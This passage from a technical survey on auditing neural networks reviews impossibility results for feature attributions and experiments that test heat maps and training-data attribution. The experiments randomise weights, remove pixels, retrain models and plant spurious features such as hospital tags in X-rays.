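Bilodeau and colleagues treat the audit as a choice between two hypotheses about how a model's output responds when one feature of one input changes by up to δ. For a suspected spurious feature, the null hypothesis is that the output stays the same, and the alternative is that it changes by at least ε. For a loan applicant who wants a different decision, the hypotheses concern whether to raise or lower the feature. The auditor sees only the attributions for that input and can use any rule, including a randomized one, to choose between the hypotheses.

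A rule's specificity is its probability of accepting the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is its probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Each is the lowest such probability over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis. A rule that always catches 99 flawed models and always misses one therefore has a sensitivity of 0, even though it detects 99% of those 100 models.

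The theorem assumes that the feature can take values outside the range the auditor is asking about, and that some of the baseline lies there. If the baseline is the training data, a single such example is enough. The theorem also assumes that the possible models include some that behave in either of the two ways inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks that set negative values to zero can do this if they are large enough.

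Under these assumptions, every rule satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An auditor who ignored the attributions and flagged 30% of models at random would have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. No rule that uses only complete and linear attributions can guarantee a better trade-off.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof constructs models that differ in the region the auditor is examining but still receive the same attribution. In the one-feature example, the attribution depends only on the outputs at 1, −0.8 and 0.8. A second model can match x² − x at those three points but follow the line 1 − x between 0.9 and 1.1, with straight lines joining the pieces.

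| x | x² − x | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Attribution at x = 1 | −0.64 | −0.64 |

One model rises at x = 1 and the other falls. Suppose an auditor's rule is to answer "rising" with probability q after seeing −0.64. The rule is right about the first model with probability q and about the second with probability 1 − q, so its guaranteed success rates can't add up to more than 1.

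Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a model exists for any behaviour near x and any attribution. They keep the model unchanged inside the auditor's range and adjust the slope of a line outside it until the baseline average produces the attribution they want. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. They also extend it to groups of features, such as all the pixels in a tag, but this requires a richer class of models.

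Bilodeau and colleagues cite a real example of the inference that the theorem undermines. In a 2021 analysis of cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares patients' survival between treatments.

Attributions can mislead even when a model isn't specially constructed. For models of the form ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the baseline above gives an attribution of 0.36a − 1 at x = 1, where the slope is 2a − 1. The signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the error rate is above 25% for a range of similar models and baselines.

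### Experiments on eight data sets

Training might still tend to produce networks whose attributions are a good guide to their behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not exclude this possibility, which they tested on eight public data sets. Five were tables of data on wines, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and abalone. The other three were the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained ten networks on each data set, using different random seeds. The networks predicted age on the abalone data and performed classification on the other seven data sets, where average test accuracy was 80% to 100%.

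For each network they took 20 test examples and examined one feature at a time. They made 20 copies of the example, moved the feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range in each copy, and ran the network on every copy. This showed them whether raising the feature increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to predict both answers from the attributions, using 40 different cut-offs.

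SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance. On images, every method was near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler, so the slope at one point was a better guide to how they behaved nearby.

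These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, but the image experiments differ from an audit for hospital tags. They treated each pixel as a feature and changed its brightness slightly, whereas removing a tag changes hundreds of pixels at once, often by a large amount. Attributions could be better at predicting the effect of removing a tag.

### Where attributions can still help

The theorem concerns small changes around one input, so it does not cover comparisons with a baseline. Suppose an auditor has a tagged X-ray and uses a copy with the tag painted out as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. Only the tag's pixels differ, so only they can receive nonzero attributions. By completeness, these attributions sum to the change in score that the tag causes. The auditor could get the same total by running the model on both images and subtracting the scores, but Integrated Gradients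 also divides it among the pixels.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers approximate copies for cases where a perfect copy without the tag isn't available. If the model's gradients are bounded and can't change too abruptly, a baseline closer to the perfect copy gives a tighter limit on how much the attributions can differ from the ideal ones.

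Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can perfectly distinguish a feature that matters from one that doesn't if the changes to the feature are small enough. SHAP and Integrated Gradients lack this guarantee because the distant baseline still affects their values. For larger changes, a gradient can even have the wrong sign. For example, the gradient of x² − x at x = 0.4 is −0.2, yet raising x to 1 increases the output from −0.24 to 0.

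### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, which is to run the model on many altered inputs. To test whether a group of k features matters, the auditor randomly changes each feature by up to δ and flags the group if the output ever changes. If the model does not use the features, the auditor never flags them, so the specificity is 1.

The sensitivity depends on how abruptly the output can change. Suppose it can't change by more than L times the largest change in any feature. If the output differs by ε at some point, it must also differ at every point within a distance of ε/L. A random trial lands in that region with probability (2ε/Lδ)ᵏ, so after n trials

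sensitivity = 1 − (1 − (2ε/Lδ)ᵏ)ⁿ

With L = 1, changes of up to 5% and an output difference of 1%, the fraction in brackets is 0.4. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, reaching 90% sensitivity takes about 22,000 trials, which Bilodeau and colleagues round to 20,000. For 20 features it takes about 200 million. The formula also assumes that the whole region lies inside the range tested. If a corner of that range cuts the region off, the fraction falls to 0.2 and the ten-feature test needs about 22 million trials.

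The test takes so much computation because it searches for any combination of small changes that affects the output. Testing the effect of pasting a known tag onto an X-ray takes one extra run of the model per image, since the auditor has already chosen the change.

### Replies and later theory

The theorem, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, is about what an auditor can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Some later papers misstate it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that the two can't coexist, although SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

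One response is to give up completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They keep linearity and build attributions from simple box-shaped functions. In one version, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature stays fixed and the others vary. The theorem does not apply to this version, but the auditor's problem remains. For a model with one feature, the attribution is just the output, which does not show whether the output is rising or falling.

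Another approach is to ask which models are simple enough to explain. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models an auditor considers possible and keep those that match the prediction and explanation for one input. They call the explanation informative if it narrows the range of possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone would.

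By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because its slope can change immediately after the point in question. They become informative if both the slope and its rate of change have known limits. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but becomes informative when there is a limit on the number of yes-or-no tests a tree applies to make a prediction. In the uninformative cases, collecting more explanations does not help, as long as the number of explanations is finite.

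Günther and colleagues' proofs concern tabular data. They count an explanation as informative only if it lets an auditor rule something out with certainty. Under this strict standard, a heat map that made it much more likely that a model uses a shortcut, but didn't prove it, could count as uninformative. The researchers accept that explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging.

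Checking explanations from the outside is also hard. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how much data an auditor needs to verify that local explanations match a model. The amount depends mainly on the size of the region each explanation covers, because the auditor needs enough examples inside each one.

Data scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over many inputs and discard the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every real example. This is possible because SHAP combines feature values from different examples, and the model's behaviour on these artificial combinations can cancel out the feature's effect.

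Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before computing SHAP values, so that the calculation also covers artificial combinations of feature values. If a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute SHAP value is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature differs from the model by a mean squared error of less than d²ε on the shuffled data. With 10 features and an average of 0.0001, the error is below 0.01. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the average would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the bound to be less than 1, which is the largest possible error for outputs between 0 and 1.

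Even an attribution that correctly describes a model can mislead an auditor about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) discusses suppressor variables, which have no association with the label but help a model use other features. Suppose one measurement on an X-ray reflects both disease and exposure, while another reflects exposure alone. A good model subtracts the second from the first. Exposure then receives an attribution because the model uses it, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that exposure predicts disease.

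When features are correlated, retraining a model can change which ones it relies on. If a tag and a scanner's noise pattern nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a network that relies on the tag and the next a network that relies on the noise. Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can at once match each network, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. Averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models steadies the ranking but leaves interchangeable features tied. Each ranking may be right about its own network, so the instability is not necessarily an error in an audit of one network, but developers shouldn't assume the audit still holds after they retrain.

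## Experiments that randomise, remove and retrain

The theorems on feature attribution cover whole classes of models, but an auditor usually has one network and one heat map. The auditor needs to know whether the map is faithful, meaning that it matches what this network computes, and can't tell by looking at it. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.) They also note that one can alter a heat map almost arbitrarily while leaving the prediction practically unchanged.

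Researchers can rarely check a map against the right answer. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew which pixels mattered to a network would not need to estimate them. Researchers instead test for consequences that a faithful explanation should have.

### Randomising the network

A heat map that depends on what a network has learned should change if the network has learned nothing. In an early test of this idea, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*) replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down until none remained, and compared the new heat maps with the originals at each stage. They also trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The network trained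 on shuffled labels reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, and Guided Grad-CAM uses it for fine detail. The maps from these two methods did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. On a knee X-ray, a map like this would probably outline a hospital's tag whether or not the classifier relied on it.

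The Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. It stayed high only when the researchers ignored the signs. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture remains visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

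Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that even a faithful map can stay similar after randomisation. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should also have kept some of its original appearance.

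Low similarity between the maps made before and after randomisation doesn't prove that a method is good. A common similarity measure, SSIM, multiplies a term for the average brightness of two patches by a term that depends on their covariance, which is high when both are bright in the same places. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance near zero and therefore an SSIM near zero, which counts as an excellent result. Binder and colleagues think this is why speckled gradient maps do so well. They found that Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did badly under randomisation but clearly beat gradients and Integrated Gradients at predicting the effect of replacing parts of an image with a blurred copy.

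Several of these researchers had helped develop LRP and so had a stake in the outcome, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on that. Given this argument, the test is still useful for rejecting a method whose maps never change, but it is a poor way to rank methods whose maps do change.

Recent papers run the test in several ways. *What Pixels Are Enough?*, a 2026 paper on a new heat-map method, randomised every layer at once, so surviving lower layers could not account for any remaining similarity. On 100 ImageNet photographs, maps from before and after randomisation had a correlation of 0.278, and the regions they highlighted overlapped by only 4%. This rules out the possibility that the method merely detects edges, though maps of pure noise would have been even less similar. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses a newer version of the test that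 measures how much more complex the map becomes after randomisation. Pure noise should score low on this version, since it is about as complex before randomisation as after.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares both the finished maps and the routes by which relevance travels back through the layers. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, one method's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after full randomisation. The routes differed from the originals about as much as those of two unrelated random networks differ from each other, so the maps largely hid the change in the calculation.

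Other researchers still treat the test as pass or fail. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, took a drop in average attribution size as confirmation that the attributions came from learned weights. This is weak evidence, because random weights could shrink every attribution without changing which parts of the image stand out.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

If a heat map correctly shows which pixels a network relies on, removing those pixels should quickly lower the network's score. *RISE* (2018) introduced two widely used measures based on this idea. The deletion curve shows the probability that the network gives to the original class as pixels are removed, from the most to the least important. The insertion curve shows the same probability as pixels are added to an empty image in the same order. A good map has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion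 curve.

Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 as the program removes each quarter of the image. The area under the deletion curve is about 0.24. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 with a worse map, the area is about 0.54.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better on the deletion curve and spread-out maps do better on the insertion curve, where the extra context helps to build a recognisable image from nothing.

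A more serious problem is that an image full of blanked pixels is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the input is strange, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect by blanking a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs with 90% of the pixels blanked, accuracy was 63.53%, which shows that the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed for the task.

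Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore blanks the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image and trains new networks from scratch. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. They applied it to 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each combination of method and share of pixels removed. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random ranking at every share from 10% to 90%, and no better than an edge filter. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients across noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad uses the variance of the gradients across the copies.

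The drawback of retraining is that the new network may use different features from the one under audit. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on a hospital's tag, and a heat map correctly highlights it. Once the tag is blanked, a new network could learn to use the lungs instead and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the correct map a poor score. Hooker and colleagues recognise that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, which is partly why they remove pixels in stages.

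The shape of the blanked area can also reveal the correct label. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, blanking the pixels that a good heat map highlights will remove the object, and the new network can classify the image from the position of the blank area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on only the black-and-white masks that show which pixels to remove. On CIFAR-10, training on the masks from one method gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images.

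ROAD instead fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole hard to detect. To test this, eight attribution methods were ranked twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with blanked pixels and 0.61 with ROAD's filling and retraining. Once the holes were filled, retraining made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD skips it. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

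Blurring a heat map can improve its score on both benchmarks, even though it adds no information about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Blurring seems to help because the pixels removed then form solid areas. On a collection of bird photographs, retrained networks were 71% accurate when half the pixels had been blanked at random, but 28% accurate when one random rectangle of the same area had been blanked. The same effect may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

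### Four ways of removing patches from a breast scan

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen show how much can depend on the method of removal. They split 1,022 MRI samples, each of a single breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", into 792 for training a transformer, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The classifier was only moderately good, with 57% accuracy on the test samples and an AUC of 0.81 for detecting malignant cases.

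They tested seven heat-map methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only the transformer's attention weights, which control how much each patch of an image draws on the others. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine these weights with gradients for a particular class. The other two were Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a modified version of Grad-CAM.

The researchers removed patches in four ways. They painted them black or white, using values more extreme than any in the test scans, or filled them with the darkest value in the same scan. They also used attention masking, which leaves the patches out of the transformer's calculations. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for the five methods that explain a particular class, averaged over the three classes.

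| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The paper prints two different figures for GMAR under attention masking, but either would be better than random.

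With black patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random order 0.355 (lower is better), and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. HiResCAM appeared slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random order 0.512, and HiResCAM was also clearly better than random. Both tests used the same network, scans and heat maps.

Poolpol and colleagues attribute the difference to how unnatural the painted patches look. A few impossibly black patches probably disrupt the network wherever they are, so its confidence collapses at much the same rate whatever the order of removal, and the methods' scores end up close together. When attention masking drops a patch, the network works only with real tissue, and its confidence depends more on which patches are left. Methods with similar scores can then change rank from one test to the next. Gradient Attention Rollout came first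 with black patches and Grad-CAM with white ones. Under attention masking they tied on the full deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead over the first 30% of removals and Grad-CAM was ahead on insertion.

The comparison also depends on whether each map explains one class or all of them. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout produce one map for all classes, and scored 0.407 and 0.413 under attention masking. To match them, the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, so part of its lead came from using a separate map for each class.

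The experiment covered only one task and one modest classifier, and attention masking works only in networks with attention. Even so, a claim that one heat-map method is the most faithful means little unless the researchers report how they removed the pixels and how removing them in random order performed in the same test.

Concept-based explanations are also harder to test, because nobody knows exactly how to delete a concept, such as a car's tyres, without disturbing others. Kumar and Ahuja instead used a simple linear formula to reconstruct the network's scores for every class from the concepts and their importance, and measured the error. To check this measure, they replaced more and more of an explanation with random concepts, which should make it less faithful. Of the measures tested, only theirs passed, and by that measure many visually compelling explanations were unfaithful.

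### Retraining without the named examples

Training-data attribution has an advantage over heat maps because researchers can retrain a network, at least a small one, to check whether an attribution is correct.

The linear datamodeling score is the usual measure of how well attributions predict the effect of removing training data. Researchers choose many random subsets of the training data, add up the attributions in each subset to predict how the output will change without it, and retrain without each subset to find the real change. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and real changes, averaged over test examples. If a method predicts changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for three subsets and the real changes are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the score is 1 because the order is correct, even though every prediction is too small.

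Influence functions did poorly in early checks of this kind. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found them fairly accurate for small, shallow networks, often wrong for ResNet-50 and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Such checks are difficult partly because training is random. Two networks trained on the same data with different starting weights will differ, and this difference can swamp the effect of removing one image. *LoRIF* (2026) averaged over 50 random seeds to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from GPT2-small's training data. This took 2,550 training runs.

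Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed the randomness from training by fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then computed the influence exactly by differentiating backwards through every training step, instead of approximating it from the finished network. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, they removed random 1% subsets of the training data and found a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and real losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

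These are by far the strongest results in this section, but to get them an auditor would need the training data and code and would have to repeat the training run. The run must also be smooth, meaning that slightly changing an example's weight only slightly changes the gradient. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Researchers can often adapt them, but an auditor can't do that for a network somebody else has already trained.

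The method also needs a separate backward pass through training for each prediction, which takes about as much compute as training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the compute needed by measuring weighted mixtures of many predictions in one pass and estimating the individual influences from the results. With the same number of passes, their estimates beat the existing alternatives on a ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

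Success with random 1% subsets may not carry over to the subset an auditor wants to remove. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that scoring examples one at a time ignores interactions between them. If a network learns the same shortcut from 500 tagged X-rays, removing any one of them will change almost nothing, because the other 499 remain. The sum of those 500 tiny effects could fall far short of the effect of removing all the X-rays together.

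A more direct test is to remove the highest-ranked examples together and retrain the model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) does this with GPT-2, removing between 50 and 300 blocks of training text. It compares the results with those from removing randomly chosen blocks, since losing any text could make the model worse.

Looking at the top-ranked examples cannot replace these tests. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which studies image generators, included programs that rank training images by visual similarity alone, without using the generator. The images these programs ranked highest looked plausible, but the programs did relatively poorly in tests that removed the selected images.

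Retraining the largest models hundreds of times is infeasible. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for data attribution, provides a substitute test of whether a method can retrieve training facts that logically imply a given statement. This test measures whether the method finds relevant text, which may not be the text that caused the model's output.

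## Experiments with planted flaws

Removing pixels from an image can show whether a heat map is plausible, but not whether an audit would find a shortcut, because nobody knows which shortcuts an ordinary network has learned. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut by adding a spurious feature, such as a hospital's tag, to the training images of one class. They train a network on the altered images, check that it relies on the feature, and then test whether the audit finds it. They also run the audit on networks without the planted flaw to measure how often it raises a false alarm.

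### Making sure the network has the flaw

Adding a tag to one class doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. In a 2020 experiment, Julius Adebayo and colleagues gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and assumed that a correct heat map would highlight only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also do well on the animals alone, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been right.

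To fix this, they scramble the labels before planting the feature. Each label in a two-class task stays the same with probability r and flips otherwise, so no rule that ignores the planted feature can have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the original content of the images is useless for predicting the labels. If every image with a positive label then gets a watermark, a network can beat 50% only by using it. The chance that a network ignoring the watermark would get 95% of 200 test images right is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

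Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way on pairs of similar bird species, planting a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Seventy passed 95% accuracy, so nearly all of their attribution should have fallen inside the altered area. None of the five methods tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in altered areas that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map.

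A heat map can also be correct when it highlights a place where nothing was added. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network can classify both by checking only the top edge, so a heat map that highlights the empty top edge of a negative image may be correct. Zhou and colleagues accept attribution to either edge, and point out that earlier tests often counted attribution to the empty edge as a mistake. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which introduced one of those tests, found that some methods were more likely than others to credit features that mattered little to the model.

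### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues, who devised the example of the engineer and the knee classifier, kept the true labels and measured each network's reliance on the planted feature after training. The planted features were an "MGH" text tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. The tasks were to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. Each feature appeared in only one class, which was pre-puberty in the bone-age task. That task had 12,282 training images and five classes, from infancy to post-puberty. They trained a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50, using five random seeds for each setting.

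A network counted as flawed if its spurious score was above 0.85, meaning that adding the feature moved more than 85% of eligible images into the associated class. A network counted as sound if its score was below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

For feature attribution, they compared pairs of heat maps using SSIM, the image-similarity measure common in randomisation tests. The known-flaw measure compares a flawed network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so a high value is good. The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps that flawed and sound networks produce for untagged images. If it is high, an auditor who has only untagged images is unlikely to notice anything wrong. The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of tagged images. A high value means the sound network appears to use the tag too. A variant compares the sound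 network's map with the ideal map for a flawed network.

These are the average similarities for bone age:

| Planted feature and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known flaw | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, compared with ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
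| Blur: known flaw | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By this standard, all four methods highlighted the tag at least moderately well when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network did not. For plain gradients, similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 for flawed networks and 0.56 for sound ones, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. Guided Backprop had the best known-flaw score and the worst false-alarm scores, which is expected because it draws edges regardless of what the network has learned.

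The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Three of the methods had values of 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag, so the maps from flawed and sound networks differed on untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps would not reveal an unknown tag. This is reasonable because two sound networks with different starting weights would also produce different maps, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag. The figures can't be judged properly without knowing how similar the maps of two sound networks are.

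The methods did badly on blur even when the researchers knew about it, with known-flaw scores of 0.13 to 0.21. However, another table in the paper's appendix gives similarities to the ideal map of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur. That table uses a differently named measure and includes no explanation of the discrepancy, so the conclusion about blur is less secure than the one about the tag.

The two other kinds of explanation also depended on the researchers already suspecting the flaw. TCAV revealed reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it did not reveal reliance on blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for flawed and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the heat maps. Finding concepts automatically, as ACE does, would not have helped much,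 because its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top when the network was flawed and the test image had a tag, so an auditor would have to start from a tagged test image. A standard check on such rankings is the share of top-ranked images from the test image's class. Flawed networks scored higher on this check, so it could make an auditor more confident in a network that relied on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues also gave some of these explanations to 200 people, but the explanations helped them little in rejecting flawed models.

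### The objection to these measures

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared across types of explanation. They tested the measures on artificial heat maps for a network that tells hearts from ovals, with a planted stripe. Ideal maps had a known-flaw score of 1.000, a cause-for-concern score of 0.991 and a false-alarm score of 0.990. Maps of random noise scored 0.965, 0.996 and 0.996. Someone who saw only the scores for the random maps would not realise that those maps contained no information.

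Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two random images, so the scale of the maps probably matters. SSIM contains small constants that prevent division by zero, and if pixel values are tiny compared with the range set in the program, these constants dominate and push the result towards 1. Because of this objection, such figures need a random map alongside them for comparison, though the bone-age figures may still be correct.

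Cardozo and colleagues propose measuring how well a separate classifier can tell flawed networks from sound ones by their explanations. For each planted feature, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the other 60 networks. It was right 82% of the time with ideal heat maps and 51% with random ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Even ideal maps fell short of 100% because they look the same for flawed and sound networks on clean images from classes with no planted feature.

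They then used real explanations from two collections of simple shapes, in which they planted a small square, a stripe or noise. The classifier's accuracy with Integrated Gradients was 72% to 83% on flat shapes and 99% to 100% on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even for clean images from classes without the planted feature, where the researchers saw no obvious sign of a flaw. Rankings of training examples did better than heat maps on the flat shapes and worse on the three-dimensional ones. Extracted concepts did worse still in most cases, but always did better than guessing.

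So the explanations contain information about a flaw that people don't see. But the classifier was trained on explanations from 140 networks already labeled as flawed or sound, and the flawed ones all had the same planted feature. An auditor who has a single hospital network and doesn't know what might be wrong with it has no such training set. The result is more relevant to a developer who trains many similar networks and wants to screen them for a known fault.

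### Chest X-rays and coughs

Other experiments have had better results. In *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023), Susu Sun and colleagues planted three kinds of artificial feature in chest X-rays. They tested five methods that explain an already trained network, along with Attri-Net, a classifier that produces its own explanations. SHAP and Attri-Net did best, and the researchers concluded that both could reliably identify the faulty reasoning. SHAP, which Adebayo and colleagues had not tested, also came first in the bird experiment.

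Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, added one of 40 coughs at a random moment to each speech recording labelled "happy" and trained a network to recognise four emotions. Its AUC for recognising happy speech rose from 0.761 with the original recordings to 0.943 with the coughs. To explain a prediction, they adapted LIME, silencing random stretches of the recording instead of greying out patches of an image. They replaced LIME's linear model with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and fitted it to predict the network's score from which tenth-of-a-second pieces were silent. The explanation consisted of the pieces that contributed most to the forest's predictions.

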